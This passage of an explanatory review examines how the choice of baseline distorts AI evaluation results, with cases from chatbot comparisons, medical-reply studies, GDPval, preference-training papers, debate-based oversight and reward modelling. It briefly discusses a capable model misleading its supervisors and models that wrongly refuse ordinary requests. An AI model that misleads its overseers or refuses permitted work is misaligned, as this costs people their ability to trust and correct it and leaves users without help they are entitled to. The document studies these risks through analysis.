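Comparing models by the ratio of their total grades makes a clear loss look like a near tie. Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's, but GPT-4 preferred ChatGPT's answer on 55% of the questions and rated Vicuna's as equal or better on the other 45%. If ties count as half a win, Vicuna's win rate was between 22.5% and 45%, depending on how many of the 45% were ties, which would put it between 35 and 215 Elo points behind. The ratio also makes much weaker models look better than they are. LLaMA, which had no training as a chatbot, scored 74% of Vicuna's total. Multiplying the two ratios gives 68%, so by this measure LLaMA would have about two thirds of ChatGPT's quality.

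Vicuna's total also changed with its opponent, from 638 against ChatGPT to 704 against Alpaca. GPT-4 saw both answers at once and apparently graded Vicuna more generously when the other answer was worse. Because 704 is higher than ChatGPT's total of 693, a reader who compared totals from the separate matchups could conclude that Vicuna was the better model.

Vicuna's win over LLaMA, an untuned model, shows mainly that training on conversations makes a model better at conversation. ChatGPT was a strong opponent, but the comparison with it still led to an inflated claim. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) investigated why models like Vicuna did so well in such comparisons. They trained their own imitation models on ChatGPT's answers, including about 50,000 shared conversations, and asked 71 crowd workers to compare the models' answers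 with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

The researchers then tested the models on factual questions with known answers. On one set, Natural Questions, ChatGPT scored 31 and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 20. After training on the broad collection of ChatGPT's answers, the LLaMA model's score fell to 15. But it had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did so 13% of the time before the training and 81% afterwards. GPT-4 described 57% of LLaMA's answers as authoritative in tone before the training and at least 98% afterwards.

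Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowd workers without expertise or much time can miss factual errors in a confident, well-organised answer. The researchers had also left out programming prompts because the workers couldn't judge them reliably, which removed one of the areas where ChatGPT was much stronger. When GPT-4 was the judge, the trends were the same, with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. A strong opponent therefore does little to stop a model from looking more capable than it is if the opponent's main advantage is accuracy and the judges don't check accuracy.

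The study did not test Vicuna itself, so it can't show how far Vicuna's score overstated its abilities. It also found that imitation can work on a narrow task. The same LLaMA model scored 27 on the factual test after being trained only on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions.

### Doctors on Reddit

The best-known comparison of a chatbot with human experts took the experts' answers from a very convenient source, r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified doctors volunteer to answer medical questions. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) randomly drew 195 exchanges from the forum and gave the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals judged each pair of answers without being told who had written them, and they preferred ChatGPT's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations.

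The doctors' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211. A quarter of the doctors' answers had 17 words or fewer. In comparisons with the doctors' longest quarter of answers, which started at about 62 words, the preference for ChatGPT fell to 62.0%. On the Elo scale, that reduces its lead from 226 points to 85. Length may not explain the whole reduction, because a doctor who writes more may also have thought more carefully about the question. But most of these longer answers were probably still much shorter than ChatGPT's.

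Ayers and colleagues had good reasons for using a forum. Privacy law prevented them from entering real patients' messages into ChatGPT, and removing the identifying details might have changed the questions. Public data also let other researchers repeat the study. Ayers and colleagues describe using forum exchanges as the study's main limitation, since a patient's own doctor may draw on an established relationship. They add that the judges were also coauthors and might have mistaken length for empathy, and that the study didn't check the answers separately for accuracy. No patients took part in the judging.

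*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* repeated the comparison with a large online sample and got a similar result, so the preference does not depend on a few judges who were also authors. The doctors' answers again came from a forum, so the repetition does not address the choice of opponent.

Other researchers replaced the forum volunteers with clinicians doing their ordinary work. Two studies used replies that clinicians had sent to patients: *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages* (Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, 2024) and *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024). For *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025), three doctors wrote replies in their usual way. *Human vs. artificial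 intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) used answers from a German hospital's advice service on medicines, where a senior doctor discusses and approves every answer before it goes out.

| Study | Source of the human answers | Length, human and AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | Volunteer doctors on Reddit | 52 and 211 words | Judges preferred AI 78.6% of the time |
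| Small and colleagues | Replies from clinics' staff | 65 and 91 words | Information about equal (3.41 for staff, 3.53 for AI, out of 5), AI better in style |
| Kim and colleagues | Clinicians' replies | 254 and 1,471 characters | Satisfaction 3.05 for clinicians, 3.96 for AI, out of 5 |
| Cavalier and colleagues | Doctors writing for the study | AI usually longer | AI ahead by 0.30 points out of 5 |
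| Krichevsky and colleagues | Hospital advice service | 77 and 186 words | Judges preferred the doctors 97–100% of the time |

The studies in the first and last rows both used ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, but it won 79% of the time against forum volunteers and at most 3% against the hospital service. In both, ChatGPT wrote far more than the doctors, so length alone was not enough to win.

The studies differed in more than the opponent. The hospital's questions came almost entirely from doctors and often concerned complicated combinations of medicines, while the Reddit questions came from the public. The researchers entered the hospital's questions in German, and GPT-3.5 was trained mostly on English text. The judges, who were again authors, also recognised ChatGPT's answers in at least 98.6% of cases, so the judging was not really blind. But their preference for the doctors' answers had a factual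 basis. The most experienced judge found errors in 56% of ChatGPT's answers and 17% of the doctors'. In one case ChatGPT described tazobactam, a drug given with antibiotics, as a sedative.

Even a professional advice service does not always beat a model. Krichevsky and colleagues cite a Danish study of a similar service in which judges, who knew which answers came from ChatGPT, rated GPT-3.5's answers as equal to or better than the doctors' in 80% of cases, and GPT-4's in 98%.

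The studies of ordinary replies have weaknesses that could favour either side. Small and colleagues excluded about a third of the messages they reviewed because judges would have needed outside information to assess the replies. Those may be the messages where a clinician's knowledge of the patient matters most. Their judges also agreed very little. Kim and colleagues tested several versions of the AI's answers and used the best one in the satisfaction survey, but did not choose the best of several clinicians. Cavalier and colleagues used only three patient messages, and doctors checked and lightly edited the AI's replies before anyone rated them.

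These studies suggest that people often prefer AI replies, especially their tone, to the brief messages busy clinicians send. They do not show that ChatGPT generally gives better medical advice than doctors, and averaging them would not show it either. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies and found that AI replies scored about one standard deviation higher for empathy. But the size of that average depends on which human replies the four studies used, and none of the ten studies in the review was a randomised trial.

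High ratings also don't mean clinicians will use the replies. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In trials at working clinics, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used.

Researchers can remove the difference in length directly, as Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) did in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* by asking ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human reply. However, forum doctors remain a popular opponent. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared doctors' Reddit replies with answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On nine of ten qualities, at least 45% of ratings of the doctors' replies were negative. Beating replies that judges rated this poorly is weak evidence of how good the newer models are.

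### Paid professionals in GDPval

OpenAI's GDPval uses a much stronger human opponent. Patwardhan and colleagues chose 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and film editors, from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. They recruited professionals with at least four years of experience (14 on average) and a record of promotion and management. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. OpenAI paid those who passed to turn their own work into tasks, each with a request and a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet or a legal document.

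The average task takes a professional about seven hours. Reviewers checked each one five times on average, and the professionals revised it in response, so the finished work is probably better than a typical first draft. The professionals also had the advantage of knowing exactly what they wanted, because they had written the requests themselves.

For the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's work with the AI model's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The models' work could still be recognisable, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and other models had distinctive habits. Two experts gave the same verdict 71% of the time.

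The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. This figure counts ties as wins, so two equal performers would each score above 50% if any of their comparisons were ties. For example, if two equally good professionals competed and the judges called 20% of the comparisons ties, each would win 40% and score 60% on "wins or ties". At that tie rate, a model that scored 50% would still be behind its opponent. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, shows wins alone by default and offers wins plus ties as an option.

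Scores rose quickly over the following year. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from 2026, gives these figures:

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals | Professionals preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 32.7% |

How ties are treated makes little difference to GPT-5.5's lead over the professionals. The professionals won only 15.1% of the comparisons, so GPT-5.5 won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more were ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro would not be ahead if about 35% or more of its comparisons were ties, so a reader would need the number of ties to be sure that it was.

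These are strong results against a serious opponent, but they cover a particular kind of work. Each request contains all the necessary background, and the model has one attempt, with no questions or feedback. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on talking to colleagues, unwritten knowledge or a company's own software, where an experienced employee may have an advantage. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Models did best on tasks that took people less than two hours, and win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. A different mix of tasks would therefore give a different win rate against the same professionals.

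The win rate also treats all losses alike. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses considered many of its answers usable but worse than the professional's. They rated about 29% of the losing answers as bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis. A company that replaced its professionals with a model that won 85% of the time could still lose money if a few of the remaining cases were very expensive.

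As models improve, most of them will beat even carefully chosen professionals, which makes the professionals less useful as a baseline for ranking models. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this and suggested replacing the professionals' work with that of increasingly strong AI models. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes Elo scores for its own version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with 1,866, and the next two models are within 10 points of it. These scores help a reader choose between models, but on their own they don't show how any of the models compares with a human professional.

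### How common are weak baselines?

The systematic evidence comes from outside preference-based evaluation. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve equations describing fluids. Of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline.

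This figure concerns measured performance in solving equations, not judges' preferences, so the share could be higher or lower in studies of chatbots. It also covers only papers that claimed a win, which are more likely to have used a weak baseline than papers that reported a loss. A method that beat a weak baseline may still be better than the best existing one, but the paper hasn't shown that. Still, the review shows that weak baselines can become normal in a field even when researchers can measure the results objectively.

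McGreivy and Hakim also found widespread reporting bias, with researchers publishing favourable results more often than unfavourable ones. This bias could make preference-based evaluations misleading even when the opponents are fair. Suppose a model is exactly as good as each of five opponents, and its developer tests it against each on a separate set of 100 prompts. By chance, the highest of the five win rates will average about 56%. A developer who reports only that comparison will appear to have beaten a respectable opponent. Readers could check for this if they knew which other opponents the developer tried, but developers rarely publish that information.

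### Why evaluators use convenient opponents

The most obvious advantage of a convenient opponent is its low cost. In GDPval, each model produced three answers to each of the 220 public tasks, and three experts judged each answer. That makes 1,980 comparisons, or roughly 2,000 hours of expert work per model. Having new professionals redo the tasks for every new model would add about 1,500 hours. Cost is a much weaker justification when the opponent is another AI model, because running a current model on a few hundred prompts is usually cheap.

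Keeping the same opponent also makes progress visible. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons in 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7 won or tied 80.3% in 2026. If the tasks and judging standards stayed the same, the whole increase reflects better models. A stronger human opponent in 2026 could have hidden that improvement.

A convenient opponent is sometimes the user's real alternative. Someone who can't afford a doctor may be choosing between ChatGPT and a volunteer on Reddit, so a comparison with the forum is more relevant to them than one with a hospital's specialists. Similarly, a win over a company's previous model can help an existing customer decide whether to upgrade, as with Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5. Heise's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* notes that OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 only with its own earlier models on one internal programming test, where GPT-5.5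 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%.

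## How do alignment results depend on what a method is compared with?

Alignment methods train a language model to act as its developers and users intend, for example by following instructions and refusing dangerous requests. To test a method, researchers often ask judges whether they prefer the trained model's answers to an opponent's. The choice of opponent affects both the size of a win and what researchers can conclude from it, because the result can reflect only differences between the trained model and that opponent.

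### InstructGPT and its opponents

InstructGPT was an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was made. The researchers started with GPT-3, which had learned only to continue text from the internet, and first trained it to imitate answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked several answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those preferences. Finally, they trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

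Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). But plain GPT-3 often doesn't treat a request as something to answer, so two of the researchers set out to create a stronger baseline. Each spent an hour looking for introductory text, including examples, that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and they kept the text that produced the highest reward model scores. Against GPT-3 with this introduction, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71% (±4 points).

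When GPT-3 was given a good prompt, InstructGPT's lead fell from about 301 Elo points to 156. So a prompt could provide roughly half of InstructGPT's advantage over plain GPT-3 without any training. The true share may be larger, since the search for a prompt took only two hours. The paper also compares InstructGPT with other versions of GPT-3, and each comparison isolates a different effect.

| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate | What the comparison isolates |
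|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% | All the training, including learning to treat a prompt as a request |
| GPT-3 with examples in its prompt | 71% | What training adds to good prompting |
| GPT-3 trained to imitate contractors' answers | 73% | What learning from preferences adds to imitation |
| GPT-3 trained on public language tasks | 78% (FLAN) and 79% (T0) | What human feedback and realistic prompts add to ordinary instruction training |

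The imitation-trained model ranked above GPT-3 prompted with examples, so InstructGPT should have beaten the imitation-trained model less often than it beat GPT-3. It beat the imitation-trained model 2 points more often instead, but that difference is within the margin of error.

Most of the test prompts came from customers who were using earlier InstructGPT models, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They repeated the test with prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and the results changed little. Contractors also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had the examples.

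The InstructGPT study's main ranking used the imitation-trained model as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. Later work on baselines supports this choice, but it still distorted some of the gaps between models. FLAN and T0 won 29.8% and 26.8% of their comparisons with the baseline, and InstructGPT won 73.4%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, InstructGPT should then have beaten FLAN 87% of the time and T0 88% of the time. In direct comparisons it won 78% and 79%, a shortfall larger than the margins of error.

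### Opponents in preference-training papers

Reinforcement learning of the kind used for InstructGPT is complicated, and researchers have proposed many simpler methods. The best known is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. DPO trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it minimises

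−log σ(β × [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, π₀ is that probability before this training, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss falls when the model becomes more likely to give the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The setting β controls how strongly the training keeps the model close to its starting point.

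Researchers who propose such a method have to choose a baseline and a set of rival methods. The judge compares each method's answers with the baseline's, and the paper reports the win rates side by side. Even a well-chosen baseline doesn't make the comparison between methods fair if the researchers trained the rivals badly.

For summaries of Reddit posts, the DPO researchers used human-written summaries as the baseline and GPT-4 as the judge. DPO won 61% of its comparisons and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, won 57%. Those figures imply that DPO would beat PPO 54% of the time. When GPT-4 compared the two methods directly, DPO won 54% of the time if the judge's instructions mentioned conciseness and 47% if they didn't. People preferred DPO in 58% of 272 responses, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The evidence therefore slightly favours DPO over PPO on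 this task.

The same two models did much worse against human summaries of news articles, where DPO won 36% and PPO 26%. Neither model had trained on news, and different people had written these summaries, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from a harder task and how much from better human summaries.

For dialogue, the baseline was the answer people had preferred in each pair in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. A language model wrote both answers in each pair, so a win shows only that DPO's answer was better than the better of that model's two. The researchers also tried a publicly available PPO model, but found no prompt or setting that made it better than the model with no preference training. They replaced it with a method that generates 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest, which they call a rough proxy for PPO. DPO did about as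 well as this computationally demanding method or better, which is a respectable result but doesn't show that DPO beats well-trained PPO.

Many later papers compare every method with one fixed opponent. According to Don-Yehiya and colleagues, these include the papers that introduced DPO and three of its successors, KTO, SimPO and ORPO. What such a comparison measures depends on which of the common opponents a paper uses.

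| Baseline | What a high win rate shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written texts | Judges prefer the model's text to what those people wrote | How it compares with better writers |
| The dataset's preferred answers | The model improves on the best answers in its kind of data | How good those answers were |
| The model before preference training | The training helped | Whether another method would have helped more |
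| A benchmark's default model | How the score compares with other papers' scores | Whether the other papers used equally good starting models and data |

Human reference texts can also become too easy to beat. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) trained a newer language model with each of eight methods, including DPO, and used GPT-4o to judge its summaries of Reddit posts against human ones. The model's summaries won 35.6% of comparisons before preference training and between 87.2% and 92.6% afterwards, depending on the method. Seven of the eight methods were within 2.4 points of one another, and the margin of error with 500 posts is about 2.5 points. The test clearly showed that preference training worked, but it gave almost no basis for choosing a method.

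### Retests with better-tuned rivals

Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested whether earlier claims that one method beat another held up after careful tuning. For each method, they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model. The original version of ORPO, which combined imitation and preference training in a single stage, scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after correction for length. When the researchers gave ORPO a separate imitation stage first, as DPO already had, its score rose to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. Comparing DPO with the original ORPO would have shown DPO almost 9 points ahead.

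Another method, ASFT, gained 43.4 points on the Reddit summaries when the researchers added and tuned a setting, β. Without it, ASFT would have looked like a failure.

They conclude that, after tuning, the methods perform about as well as DPO or worse. But some differences remained. On Arena-Hard, with an 8-billion-parameter model, the four methods that learn from the difference between two answers scored 19.0% to 21.5%, while the four that raise or lower each answer's score separately scored 13.5% to 17.3%. The same split appeared with another model of similar size, but not clearly with a smaller one.

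Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, complain that researchers usually test new methods against "few, inconsistent baselines". They gave 17 methods equal computing budgets for tuning and completed more than 3,500 training runs. Their baseline was the model before preference training, and the judge was a reward model larger than the one used in training. The table shows four of the methods.

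| Method | Win rate on summaries | Win rate on dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

Each figure comes from 200 prompts, so its margin of error is 6 to 7 points. The judge was also only about 70% accurate. GRPO's lead over DPO on summaries is therefore uncertain, but IPO's drop between tasks is too large to be chance. Testing IPO only on summaries would have been misleading. The version of DPO in this study collected new preferences during training, unlike the original, so the figures don't directly test the 2023 paper's claims.

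Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 of its variants on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Over five training runs each, no variant was significantly better than DPO. The best scored 4.1 points higher, but with so many comparisons, that lead could be due to chance. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. But with a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO came first among the five methods tested, scoring 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%.

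These scores measure correct answers rather than preferences. Li also used the same learning rate for all the methods instead of tuning each one, so the study compares them fairly under identical conditions but doesn't show how well each method performs at its best.

A comparison can be unfair when methods use identical settings, and also when they use published ones. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and Salinas (2026) trained models using DPO with many combinations of settings and found that the best learning rate changed with model size. Settings that worked well on one dataset did not carry over to another. They conclude that researchers must tune DPO for the model, data and evaluation at hand. Copying DPO's settings from an earlier paper is therefore not enough to make it a strong baseline.

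Tuning one method more than another can create a lead, just as publishing only the best of several ratings can. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The best of 24 settings for one method will then beat a single setting for the other by about 3.9 points on average.

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that its new method beat every other method tested by about 6 points in win rate with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It also reports that many variants of DPO, including CPO and KTO, failed to beat ordinary DPO, which agrees with the retests. The 6-point gain is larger than the one in the example, and nothing suggests that the researchers neglected the other methods. But readers need to know how many settings they tried for each method before attributing the whole gain to the new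 idea.

### Debate, a single adviser and no help at all

The choice of baseline matters in the same way in research on scalable oversight, which asks how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One proposal is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story and quote from it. The judge saw only the question, two possible answers and the arguments.

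The researchers compared debate with two simpler arrangements. In the first, the judge answered alone. In the second, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the answers. The table shows how often the judges chose correctly.

| Judge | Alone | With one adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

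Debate improved human judges' accuracy by 28 percentage points compared with no help, but by only 10 compared with advice from a single model that had read the story. Most of the 28-point improvement was therefore available without a second debater. For AI judges, most of the improvement depended on hearing two sides.

The adviser is a useful comparison because it also gives the judge information from the story. Khan and colleagues limited both debate and consultancy to 900 words, so debate could not win simply by providing more text. Consultancy is also closer to how people use AI now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the person in charge often decides whether to accept one model's answer.

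The adviser in these experiments argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusts it gets only 50% of answers right. Khan and colleagues did this to match debate, where one side is always wrong, and because a judge cannot know an adviser's intentions.

An adviser that was usually right would be much harder to beat. If human judges answer correctly 95% of the time when the adviser is right and 61% when it is wrong, they average 78% with an adviser that is right half the time, as in the experiment. If they behaved the same way with an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would average about 92%, higher than the 88% for debate. But debate researchers mainly worry about a capable model that misleads its supervisors, and average accuracy with an honest adviser does not test that case.

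In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat the randomly assigned adviser on every task. Against a judge answering alone, debate did better on reading tasks where the debaters had information the judge lacked, but had mixed results on other tasks. Comparing debate only with the adviser would have made it look useful on every task.

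Kenton and colleagues also let the models choose which answer to defend. Judges still accepted the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy, so debate's advantage doesn't depend entirely on making the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time.

These studies measure accuracy, so the 88% doesn't depend on an opponent the way a win rate does. Readers can compare it with 60%, 78% or the result of a future method. But the claim that debate helps is about a difference, and the size of that difference depends on the alternative. The same is true when a developer claims that training made a model more aligned. The problem is worse with win rates, because readers usually can't switch to another opponent without collecting new judgments.

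Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by having them write several versions of each argument and selecting the most convincing. This made judges more accurate in debates, because persuasion helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side, but less accurate with a single adviser. The main results used the most convincing of 16 versions for both arrangements, so a less persuasive adviser would probably have been a stronger baseline to compare debate with.

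### When the opponent refuses everything

A harmlessness win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge considers a model's answer less harmful than the opponent's. Its meaning depends heavily on how often the opponent refuses.

Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 10 of 100 ordinary ones. A judge compares its responses with another model's. The judge rates refusals as more harmless than answers on the dangerous requests, and answers as more helpful than refusals on the ordinary ones. If both models refuse or both answer, the judge calls a tie, which counts as half a win.

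| Opponent | Harmlessness win rate, dangerous requests | Helpfulness win rate, ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses nothing | 90% | 45% |
| Refuses everything | 40% | 95% |

A developer could truthfully report win rates of 90% for harmlessness and 95% for helpfulness by using a different baseline for each. If it used either baseline for both, one of the two win rates would be below 50%.

If a model refuses a share r of the dangerous requests, its harmlessness win rate is (1 + r) / 2 against an opponent that refuses nothing and r / 2 against one that refuses everything. The first figure is always 50 percentage points higher. A model that answers every dangerous request still scores 50% against an equally compliant opponent, so a respectable-looking score may come from a model with no safeguards.

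In this simple example, models rank in the same order against both opponents. Real judges also prefer some refusals to others, and may favour one that gives a reason or suggests a safer alternative. Much of a model's score against an opponent that refuses everything would then depend on how well the model refuses, while its score against an opponent that refuses nothing would depend mostly on whether it refuses at all. A model that rarely refuses, but does so gracefully, could do relatively well against the first opponent and badly against the second.

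Results also depend on the judge's instructions. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) uses separate prompts to ask an AI judge about helpfulness and harmlessness, which shows when a model gains on one at the expense of the other. A single question about which answer is better leaves the judge to decide how much each matters. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first during InstructGPT's training, but asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A refusal that lost a comparison in training could therefore win the same comparison in the evaluation.

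They also stopped asking contractors whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because this required too much speculation about how someone would use it. Contractors instead judged narrower points, such as whether the answer contained violent content or insulted a protected group. Such judgments can be used to calculate a separate failure rate for each model. On tasks where the models should have used only the text provided, InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers and GPT-3 did so in 41%. Readers can see that InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 but still failed in about one answer in five.

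### The answers a reward model learns from

The choice of opponents can also affect training, because reward models learn from people's comparisons of a limited set of answers, and each answer's score depends on which others are in the set. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that the usual way of fitting a reward model is sensitive to clones, which are near-duplicate answers. Like leaderboard scores, the fitted rewards follow average win rates against all the answers in the data, so a type of answer that appears ten times counts ten times as an opponent. If A, B, X and Y in the earlier four-model example were answers instead of models, adding a copy of X would give B a higher reward than A.

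Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to clones if the change in rewards from adding an answer becomes arbitrarily small when that answer is close enough to an existing one. They prove that the standard method fails this test even when the win rates for every pair are accurate, so collecting more votes would not solve the problem.

Their solution gives each answer a weight based on how unusual it is. They represent answers as points in a space where similar answers are close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In one of their examples, three answers are at corners of a square, and one of them has a weight of 37.5%. Adding a near-copy of that answer brings the pair's combined weight to 42%. With equal weights, the pair's share would have risen from a third to a half. Fitting the reward model with the new weights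 makes it robust to clones if people feel similarly about similar answers.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrated the problem with AI-written descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. GPT-4o mini played three types of judge, who cared about these topics to different degrees. A reward model trained on the original data gave romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-duplicates, the standard method gave art the highest average reward, although the simulated judges' tastes had not changed. With the weighted method, the rewards stayed about the same.

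This kind of error misleads readers of a leaderboard, but in a reward model it can change what a chatbot learns to write. For example, a chatbot trained on the second set of Paris descriptions would learn to talk about art. DPO is probably vulnerable too, because it fits the same Bradley-Terry formula to pairs of answers, though the study tested only separate reward models.

How often this happens in practice is unknown. The Paris data were designed to show the effect, and Procaccia and colleagues say that ordinary descriptions of the city might not divide so neatly into topics. Real training data may well contain many similar answers. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and most of the answers came from closely related versions of one model. However, each new answer usually appears in comparisons for only one prompt, whereas the theory assumes plenty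 of data on every pair. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers first, but the results may then depend on how the groups are chosen.

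## Which evaluation designs reduce the influence of the baseline?

Several designs reduce the influence of opponents, but none removes it completely. In the simplest, evaluators keep the existing method but choose a mid-ranked baseline, give less weight to wins by low-ranked models, or have developers rank their own models. Larger changes affect which comparisons evaluators collect or how they combine them.

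| Design | What it fixes | What it leaves open | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs tournament | Dependence on one baseline | Dependence on the pool, including copies | Every pair of models on every prompt |
| Swiss-style tournament | The same, at lower cost | The same, plus uneven matching | A few opponents per model |
| Head-to-head majorities | Most of the effect of copies | Cycles, and the size of each win | Enough votes on every pair |
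| Game-based rating | Duplicate prompts and models | Biased judges | Every pair of models on every prompt |
| Pluralistic leaderboard | Neglect of large groups of users | Which model is stronger | Several votes from each user |

### Comparing every pair

A round-robin tournament compares every pair of models, so it needs no baseline. Xu and colleagues ran one with the 20 models in their AlpacaEval study and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results. They used the judge's probabilities directly, so a 60% preference counted as 0.6 of a win.

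The tournament's ranking was closer to Chatbot Arena's than the ranking from AlpacaEval's single baseline was. With both corrected for length, the tournament's ranking ordered 13 of the 190 pairs of models differently from Chatbot Arena's, compared with 17 for the single baseline (Kendall's tau of 86.3% and 82.1%). Without the correction, the counts were 30 and 35. Correcting for length therefore removed about four times as many disagreements as replacing the baseline did, and it requires no extra verdicts. With one judge and 20 models, some of the tournament's gain could be luck.

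To reduce the cost, Xu and colleagues propose SWIM (Swiss-Wise Iterative Matchmaking). It borrows from Swiss-system chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar results. SWIM adds models to the ranking one at a time:

1. Compare the new model with a randomly chosen ranked model on every prompt.
2. Fit the Bradley-Terry scores again.
3. Compare the new model with the ranked model whose score is now closest to its own, skipping any it has already met.
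4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the new model has met log₂(M) opponents, rounded up, where M is the number of models already ranked.

When the leaderboard doubles in size, each new model has to face only one more opponent. The table shows how many pairs of models a judge must compare on the full set of prompts.

| Task | Fixed baseline | SWIM | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 20 models | 19 | 65 | 190 |
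| Add one model to 20 | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Add one model to 427 | 1 | 9 | 427 |

SWIM agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as closely as the full tournament did, and both agreed with it more closely than the single baseline did. Xu and colleagues ran this test without the length correction, so the 86.3% figure applies only to the full tournament.

SWIM mostly compares a new model with others of similar strength. This is efficient if the Bradley-Terry model is right, because close matches provide the most information about a model's score. If Bradley-Terry is wrong, two neighbouring models may be ranked in a particular order because they faced different opponents. Neither kind of tournament solves the problem of copies, as the four-model example showed.

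### Counting head-to-head majorities

Another approach is to keep the all-pairs results but combine them differently. Of the nine voting rules that Lanctot and colleagues compared, five always choose the Condorcet winner if there is one. The simplest is the Copeland rule, which gives a model one point for each rival it beats and half a point for each tie. The table shows the rule's results for the four-model example, with and without the copy of X.

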